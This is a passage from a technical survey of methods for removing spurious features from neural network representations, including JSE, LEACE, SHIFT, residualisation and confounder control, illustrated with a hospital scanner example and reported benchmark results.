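An earlier method keeps A intact by giving up on complete erasure. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, look for the directions that carry the nuisance factor and the directions that carry the label at the same time. Joint subspace estimation (JSE) fits two logistic regressions together, minimising

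loss(Z predicted from w_z · x) + loss(Y predicted from w_y · x), subject to w_z · w_y = 0

The constraint expresses the method's main assumption, that the two kinds of information occupy perpendicular directions in the network. Y and Z can still be correlated. For instance, A and B occupy perpendicular directions even though their values have a correlation of 0.6.

The label and the nuisance may each need several directions, so JSE repeats the fit. It first sets aside the label directions it finds, one at a time, so they can't influence its estimate of the nuisance direction. It then removes that nuisance direction from the activations and looks for another.

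A direction v counts as a "proper spurious direction" only if it passes two tests. Let L_z(v) be the average error when predicting Z from x · v alone, and L_y(v) the average error when predicting Y from it. The direction has to satisfy both

L_z(v) < L_z(constant guess)

L_z(v) < L_y(v) + Δ

The first test checks whether the direction predicts the nuisance factor at all. The second checks whether it predicts the nuisance factor better than it predicts the label, by a margin Δ. This margin is normally zero, but researchers can change it if one property is inherently harder to predict. Null-space projection uses only the first test.

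To decide whether a difference in error is larger than chance would produce, JSE uses a t-statistic,

t = (d̄ − Δ) / standard error of d̄, with d̄ = (d̄₁ + d̄₂ + d̄₃ + d̄₄) / 4

where each d̄ᵢ is the average difference in one of the four combinations of label and nuisance factor. For the first test, Δ is zero. The equal weights matter because a nuisance direction also predicts the label in correlated data. B gives the right diagnosis for 80% of the hospital's patients, but its average accuracy over the four groups is only 50%.

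In the hospital example, JSE assigns B to the scanner and A to the disease. B passes both tests, so JSE removes it. A then fails both. It indicates the right scanner in only two of the four groups, so when the groups are weighted equally, its average error is higher than that of a constant guess. It also predicts the disease better than it predicts the scanner. JSE therefore stops and leaves A unchanged, so a probe can still use A to identify the right scanner for 800 of the 1,000 patients.

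Holstege, Wouters and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets. The toy data had 20 dimensions, one carrying the label and another the nuisance factor. Waterbirds is the set of birds pasted onto land or water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the nuisance factor was the person's sex. In MultiNLI, the task was to recognise when two sentences contradict each other, and the nuisance factor was a pair of exclamation marks after the second sentence. The table gives accuracy on the worst group when the link between label and nuisance factor was strongest in training (a correlation of 0.9 in the toy data and a 90% match in the other datasets) and absent in testing.

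| Method | Toy data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 68.4% | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| Null-space projection | 47.1% | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| LEACE | 51.0% | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 80.3% | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds, LEACE did worse than no removal. With LEACE, the classifier correctly classified 91% and 95% of the two kinds of bird on their unusual backgrounds, but only 61% and 79% on their usual ones. The hospital calculation predicts this, since LEACE brings the two most common groups closest together.

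The results for JSE are strong, but the toy data were built to satisfy its assumption that the two directions are orthogonal. When the researchers set the angle between them to 75 degrees, JSE removed a little of the label information and left some of the nuisance information, though it still beat the other methods. JSE also has trouble telling the two directions apart when there are few examples and the correlation is very strong. On MultiNLI, LEACE had higher worst-group accuracy than JSE, and their average accuracies were almost equal. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning BERT made the two kinds of information overlap.

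In a further test on MultiNLI, they trained BERT only on sentences without the exclamation marks, so training gave the model no reason to use them. A good removal method should then leave its accuracy unchanged, and only JSE did.

### Full removal or an intact disease detector

LEACE shrinks the gap, but a worse problem is that it turns A from a clean disease detector into a mixed feature. Before erasure, A had the same value for every sick patient. In the table of patients after LEACE, it is 0.4 for sick patients on portable machines and 1.6 for those on fixed ones, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can now read the scanner type from A.

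He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this is unavoidable. The covariance between a feature F and the nuisance factor has two parts:

Cov(F, Z) = E[Cov(F, Z | Y)] + Cov(E[F | Y], E[Z | Y])

A feature's dependence on the scanner (Z) has two parts. The first is the dependence among patients with the same disease status (Y), and the second comes from the disease's correlation with the scanner. For feature A, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.6. After LEACE, they are −0.38 and 0.38, so the total is zero only because a new dependence on the scanner cancels the part due to the disease. If Y and Z are correlated and the feature's average still differs between sick and healthy patients, the second part can't be zero. Making the total zero then requires a dependence on Z within at least one disease group. SPLICE has the same problem.

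The problem gets worse if the model moves to a hospital where scanner type is unrelated to disease. The original A would be uncorrelated with portable scanning there, but the erased version, Y − 0.6Z, would have a correlation of −0.51 with it. Erasure tuned to the first hospital would therefore introduce a scanner effect at the second.

He, Li and colleagues therefore remove only the dependence within disease groups. They keep LEACE's formula but compute the covariance with Z separately among sick and healthy patients instead of across all patients. In the hospital example, this leaves A unchanged and turns B into 0.6A, so the activations contain no information about the scanner beyond what can be inferred from the disease.

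They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest drain. They wanted to protect privacy, because a drain reveals a patient's treatment, but the drain is also the shortcut that Fel and colleagues studied. About 88% of the patients with a drain had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The table gives AUCs for one medical image network.

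| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Drain, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Drain, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, LEACE and the other method hide drains about equally well. Across all patients together, drains are harder to predict after LEACE, so an auditor who looked only at that result would prefer it. The difference arises because LEACE also protects against guessing the drain from the diagnosis, which makes the linear diagnosis much worse. After LEACE, the linear classifier was also worse at detecting collapsed lungs with drains than those without, the reverse of the original pattern.

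Only 170 X-rays showed a drain without a collapsed lung, so the estimate for that group is rough. In a second experiment on 85 pairs of facial attributes, erasing within groups did clearly better only for strongly correlated pairs.

Neither method hides much from a nonlinear classifier. After LEACE, small neural networks still recovered the facial attributes with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90, compared with about 0.55 for linear classifiers.

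How much to remove depends on the purpose. If nobody is allowed to infer Z from the activations, A can't be left untouched, and partial removal may be worth considering. Subtracting 0.3Z from A lowers its correlation with the scanner from 0.60 to 0.35 and its correlation with the disease only from 1.00 to 0.96. Removing the rest of the correlation with the scanner lowers the correlation with the disease to 0.80, so most of the loss in disease correlation comes from the last part of the removal. But if the purpose is a diagnosis that works in other hospitals, subtracting anything from A does harm, and the right transformation removes B and leaves A alone.

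### When the network has only C

All these methods can work because A and B are separate. Suppose instead that the network has only feature C, whose covariance on the standardised scale is 0.82 with both the disease and the scanner. A linear transformation of a single feature multiplies it by some number p. Erasing the scanner requires 0.82p = 0, so p must be 0, and the model then gives every patient the same diagnosis.

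SPLICE has no solution here because it would also require 0.82p = 0.82. Erasing only within disease groups doesn't help either, because C depends on the scanner among sick patients. JSE keeps C, since C predicts the disease exactly as well as it predicts the scanner and so fails the second test. The only options are to lose the disease information or to keep the scanner information with it.

Adding B gives LEACE a separate measurement of the scanner to subtract. With C coded as 0 or 1 again, its average is 0.8 on portable machines and 0 on fixed ones. Subtracting these averages gives 0.2 for sick patients and −0.8 for healthy patients on portable machines, and 0 for everyone on fixed machines. The result has no covariance with the scanner, and its correlation with the disease is 0.57, down from 0.82.

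But a retrained logistic regression would put its cut-off between 0 and 0.2, and would then give the same diagnoses as C did before. Linear erasure equalizes the average score on the two machines, but it doesn't control how many patients on each machine score above a cut-off. The model would still miss all 100 sick patients on fixed machines, because neither B nor C distinguishes them from the healthy patients scanned there.

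## Keeping, deleting, splitting or correcting for mixed features

When linear erasure can't separate disease from scanner, the auditor still has to decide what to do about feature C. If the model has no other useful information, deleting C would reduce its correct diagnoses from 900 to 500. That is a good argument for keeping C, at least until the hospital has something better.

### Keeping a feature that the task needs

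Similarly, the word "not" is necessary but not sufficient for judging many sentences. Joshi and colleagues ran two experiments on what happens when researchers try to stop a model from relying on such a feature. The model, RoBERTa-large, had to judge how a second sentence relates to a first. The necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. For comparison, the researchers added an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks, to a quarter of the examples and gave 90% of those examples the same label.

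In the first experiment, the researchers rebalanced the training data so that each label was equally common whether or not the feature was present. They then trained the model on one group of examples and tested it on the other. When the feature was exclamation marks, the model did about equally well on both groups. When it was word overlap, a model trained on pairs that shared more than 80% of their words did poorly on pairs that shared less than 20%, especially when the second sentence did follow from the first. Rebalancing had removed the correlation between overlap and the label, so that correlation can't explain the failure. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups need different knowledge. The model may only need to know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same thing for a high-overlap pair, but may need to know that northern Canada is cold for a low-overlap one.

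In the second experiment, they trained the model on balanced data and then removed each feature by iterative null-space projection. After about 300 rounds of removing overlap, a probe's accuracy at detecting it dropped sharply, and so did the model's accuracy on high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow. Removing the exclamation-mark feature made little difference. This supports keeping overlap, but 300 rounds could remove nearly a third of RoBERTa-large's 1,024 dimensions, which might damage the model regardless of what those dimensions contained. Removing the same number of random directions would be a useful control.

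Rebalancing doesn't remove a necessary feature from the network. A probe detected overlap with 90.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 91.5% after rebalancing. Finding such a feature in a rebalanced model therefore doesn't show that the rebalancing failed.

A model that keeps a mixed feature may go on treating it as sufficient. Joshi and colleagues recommend more training examples of the rarer combinations, or larger models. In the hospital, the first option would mean collecting more X-rays of sick patients taken on fixed machines, so that training is more likely to produce a feature like A.

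Another approach keeps every feature but trains the classifier to respond less to the suspicious ones. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) adds noise to each dimension of a representation in proportion to its correlation with the label, then penalises the classifier if the noise changes its answer. On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.3%. But it assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than task features do. One of the paper's tests, on coloured digits, is built so that this is true, with colour matching the label 90% of the time and the digit only 75%. The assumption is false in the hospital, where feature A, with a correlation of 1.00, would get the most noise and B, with 0.60, the least.

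### Deleting latents that look irrelevant

Marks and colleagues introduced a procedure for deleting latents in 2024, called SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming):

1. Estimate which latents have the largest effect on a classifier's accuracy.
2. Ask a person to inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. If possible, train the classifier a little further without them.

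The test used short biographies of nurses and professors, with training data in which gender matched profession perfectly. The resulting classifier was right on only 63% of a balanced test set. Setting 55 latents to zero raised its accuracy to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

Later experiments showed that this task was easier than it looked. Ten of the 55 latents came from an autoencoder placed directly after the embedding layer, before the model combines each word with its neighbours. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for deleting only the other 45. A classifier trained without an autoencoder, on the same lopsided data but with pronouns and gendered titles removed from the text, reached 93.7%. SHIFT may still work on harder problems, but success on a task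 that depends on words like "she" and "Mr" is weak evidence that it can remove a concept spread across a whole passage or image.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal. Instead of asking a person, it trains a second probe to predict the nuisance factor and deletes the latents that contribute most to that probe. It then measures the original classifier's accuracy on balanced data, without retraining it:

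score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label − accuracy before)

The score is 1 if deletion recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and 0 if it recovers none. Marks and colleagues' result before further training would score (88.5 − 63) / (93 − 63), or 0.85.

Recent scores are much lower. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b scored 0.174 with 10 latents deleted and 0.351 with 500 deleted. With 500 deletions, the scores of two autoencoders must differ by at least 0.086 to distinguish them reliably from a single run of each.

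A more basic problem is that better autoencoders can score worse on the benchmark. Chanin trained four autoencoders and found that their scores with 500 deleted latents fell during training. Two of the four also got worse with 10 deletions. On artificial data with known features, better autoencoders got lower scores when the benchmark deleted many latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), an earlier study that deleted 50 latents, had found that scores generally rose during training. Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use the benchmark to evaluate autoencoders, but some still do, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). In *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), a new training method scored higher than the standard one at every sparsity level on one language model, but slightly lower at some levels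 on another. Chanin's results are a reason not to read much into the small differences.

Even a reliable score would describe only one dictionary of the network's features. Suppose the hospital's network stores disease and scanner separately, but the dictionary has the three combined latents described earlier: disease on a fixed machine, no disease on a portable machine, and disease on a portable machine. The network diagnoses disease when either disease latent fires, so it diagnoses every patient correctly. Deleting the two latents that respond to portable machines makes it miss 400 sick patients. If the dictionary instead had one latent for disease and one for the scanner, the auditor could delete the scanner latent without reducing accuracy.

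### Splitting a mixed latent

An auditor with the wrong dictionary can train another one, and may want to make it larger. *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that narrow autoencoders tend to merge correlated features that don't have latents of their own. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations built from known features, stronger correlations between features made latents slightly worse at detecting individual ones.

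In the hospital example, however, a larger dictionary makes things worse, because the combined latents appear only if there is room for a third latent. Enlarging a dictionary therefore helps when it has too few latents for the features, but it can produce new conjunctions when each feature already has its own latent.

The auditor can tell the difference by checking how often each new latent fires in the four groups of patients. If one disease latent fires only on portable machines and another only on fixed ones, the split has produced conjunctions of disease and machine type. Deleting only one of these would be a mistake, but they can still be useful together because they cover all 500 sick patients, and a classifier that gives them equal weight treats both machines alike.

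Some conjunctions are also in the network itself, not just in the dictionary. Joshi and colleagues point out that a model has to combine "not" with other words to understand a double negative, so a latent for the combination may describe the model correctly. If the hospital's network has only feature C, no dictionary can split it, because every new latent would be a function of C, and C has the same value for sick and healthy patients on a fixed machine.

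The most relevant test on medical images combines a larger dictionary with deletion. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used a pathology model that summarises microscope images of prostate tissue in 768 numbers, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 latents on those numbers. The images came in matched pairs from two scanning set-ups, ScanA and ScanB, so relapse should be equally common in both sets. A latent that only predicts relapse therefore can't help identify the scanner.

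The researchers trained a linear classifier on the latents to tell the two set-ups apart. They then masked (set to zero) the latents with the highest weights for ScanB and trained another linear classifier on ScanA images to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table shows the second classifier's AUC.

| Test images | Original 768 numbers | All latents | 256 latents masked | 3,500 latents masked |
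|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanA and ScanB (average) | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Four new set-ups (average) | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |
| ScanA.thin, one of the four | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |

Masking 256 latents barely changed the results. On the new set-ups, only the most extreme masking beat the original numbers, and by less than one point. On ScanA.thin, every version of the autoencoder did worse than using no autoencoder.

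Witte and colleagues attribute the gain from masking 3,500 latents to removing scanner information. But they ranked the latents from most typical of ScanB to most typical of ScanA, so the 340 that survived should be those most typical of ScanA. All four new set-ups are variants of ScanA. The gain may therefore have come from specialising in ScanA, or just from giving the classifier fewer inputs. Masking 3,500 latents at random would help separate these explanations.

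### Suppressing a feature only in some contexts

Deleting a feature affects every image, including those where it is useful. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing its hurdle feature may also suppress stripes, which the network needs for recognising zebras.

Their starting point is an existing correction that replaces the activation vector a with

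a − v (v · (a − m))

where v is a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted object and m is the average activation vector of images without it. The result has the same value along v as an average image without the object. Bareeva and colleagues apply the correction only when a condition holds. For example, the network might have predicted a class linked to the object, or a detector might have found the object in the image. An expert can also trigger the correction by hand.

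Bareeva and colleagues also measured how accurate such directions are. They added a green box to pictures of artificial birds and compared the real change in activations with several estimates of v. The best estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the real change, and the worst, from a linear classifier, had 0.04. For light reflections added to photographs of skin lesions, the similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.62. Even the best direction is partly wrong, so applying it to fewer images should do less damage. They report that it did, and that the networks' reliance on the unwanted objects stayed low.

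This approach seems best suited to features whose status depends on the class. The mountain neuron that Singla and colleagues described is spurious for marmots and core for volcanoes, so a network could suppress it only when its first prediction is "marmot". This fails if a mountain makes the network mistake a marmot for a volcano, because the network then doesn't suppress the neuron.

Suppressing feature C only on certain scanners is useless, because C fires only on portable machines. Suppressing it on those machines deletes it completely, and suppressing it on fixed machines changes nothing.

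### Subtracting what nuisance variables predict

An auditor who can't change the network may still be able to correct its output. Residualising a score means predicting it from nuisance variables by regression and subtracting the prediction:

adjusted score = score − score predicted from the nuisance variables

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, tested residualising on a reward model, which scores the quality of a language model's answers. For each of 353 programming problems, they prepared a correct and a faulty solution, each with and without comments. Comments don't affect whether code works, but they raised the score. The reward model scored the correct solution higher 50.7% of the time when only the faulty one had comments, and 61.5% of the time when only the correct one did. Residualising raised the first figure to 58.6% and lowered the second to 55.0%.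 It hardly changed the score gap between correct and faulty code when both or neither had comments.

The method worked because Weon and Kang had made comments equally common in correct and faulty code, so nothing they subtracted could carry information about correctness. But the correction didn't transfer well to three other styles of edit, where it reduced one effect, overcorrected another and made the third larger. Correcting for length alone made the effect of adding explanatory comments to correct code several times larger.

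An improvement on unbalanced data can be misleading. In another test, a model scored sentences by whether they answered a question. Weon and Kang subtracted from the scores what word overlap, length and similar surface cues predicted, then measured AUC separately on the examples that a predictor using only these cues got wrong. They also simulated a score that didn't use the surface cue.

| Score | Examples where surface cues mislead | All examples |
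|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.706 → 0.882 | 0.932 → 0.836 |
| Simulated score that ignores the surface cue | 0.903 → 0.987 | 0.973 → 0.748 |

In the simulation, there was nothing to correct, yet adjusting the score improved it on the selected examples but made it much worse overall. Choosing examples where the surface cues mislead favours any method that subtracts those cues. Weon and Kang therefore recommend reporting both numbers and never replacing the original score with the adjusted one.

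They also sampled the code so that comments were increasingly correlated with correctness. When the correlation was perfect, residualising made three language-model judges prefer the correct solution 27 to 33 percentage points less often, although the judges had shown no overall dependence on comments. Residualising would also remove part of the disease signal from Feature A in the hospital example, as linear erasure did.

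One way to limit the loss is to remove only strong overlaps. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's representation with a simpler set of features chosen by experts, and removes only the directions whose correlation between the two exceeds a threshold. In a toy example with correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 removes the first two directions and keeps the others, while full erasure removes all four. But a single yes-or-no factor such as scanner type gives only one shared direction, so the method either matches full erasure or removes nothing.

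### Controlling for the nuisance factor

Statisticians usually deal with confounding by adding the confounder to the regression. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that shortcut learning is what happens when a network leaves it out. They assume that the expected outcome is a sum of two effects, one of the image X and one of the nuisance factor Z:

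E[Y | X, Z] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z)

A network that sees only the image then learns

f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X]

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. The network infers Z from the image and adds Z's expected effect to its prediction. For example, if men drink more than women, a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans may give a higher score to any brain that looks male.

Subtracting the average prediction for each value of Z makes the predictions uncorrelated with Z, but Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that it doesn't generally remove the bias. By their formula, no bias remains if Z can be determined exactly from the image, as the scanner can be from B, but some remains if the image gives only a rough indication of Z.

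The subtraction also removes the part of the image's effect that Z causes, which may be legitimate. Suppose brain shrinkage raises the risk of a disease and averages 3 on some scale in older people and 1 in younger people. After the averages are subtracted, an older person with a value of 3 and a younger one with a value of 1 both score zero, although the older person has lost more tissue and is at greater risk. This is the right result for judging whether a brain is unusual for its age, but not for predicting who is likely to become ill.

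Pfeuffer and colleagues instead keep the trained network and refit its last layer with Z as an extra input. To make a prediction, they average the model's output over the values that Z takes in the training data, so they don't need to know the new patient's Z. They tested this by using brain scans from the UK Biobank to identify heavy drinkers. Networks trained on data in which age was unrelated to drinking had an AUC of about 0.70. When they resampled the training data to link age with drinking, the AUC on balanced test data fell to about 0.62. Controlling for age recovered most of the loss, but only if they fitted the last layer on different people from those used to train the rest of the network. The method requires records of Z, and errors in them leave some of the bias in place.

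In the hospital, refitting a model that has only feature C gives

predicted probability of disease = 0.2 + C − 0.2Z

where Z is 1 for a portable machine. This matches the share of sick patients in every group, but it doesn't find the 100 sick patients whom C misses. It does show where they are. When C is silent, a patient scanned on a portable machine is certainly healthy, while one scanned on a fixed machine has a 20% chance of being sick. The hospital could therefore keep C and send all 500 patients scanned on fixed machines to a radiologist for a second reading. Averaging over Z, as Pfeuffer and colleagues do, would hide this difference.

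### Choosing between the options

The table matches each option to what the auditor has measured and can change. Its last column applies the earlier rule, which compares the harm from losing a legitimate feature with the harm from keeping a spurious one.

| Option | Does the auditor need to have measured Z? | Does anyone need to retrain the model? | When the costs favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the feature | No | No | Losing disease information costs more than relying on the scanner |
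| Keep it and add examples of rare combinations | Yes, to find them | Yes | Both mistakes are costly and there is time to collect data |
| Keep it and send the patients it can't assess to a doctor | Yes, for every patient | No | Missed diagnoses cost more than extra readings |
| Delete the feature | No, if a person can recognise it as irrelevant | No, though further training helps | Relying on the scanner costs more than losing disease information |
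| Split it, then delete the scanner part | Yes, to check the new latents | Only the autoencoder, and perhaps the last layer | Both mistakes are costly and the network stores the two parts separately |
| Suppress it in some contexts | No, if the predicted class is the condition | No | The feature is harmful for some classes and needed for others |
| Subtract what Z predicts from the score | Yes, for every patient | No | A scanner effect on the score costs more than a weaker disease signal |
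| Refit the last layer with Z as an input | Yes, for the training data | Only the last layer | Both mistakes are costly and the records of Z are accurate |
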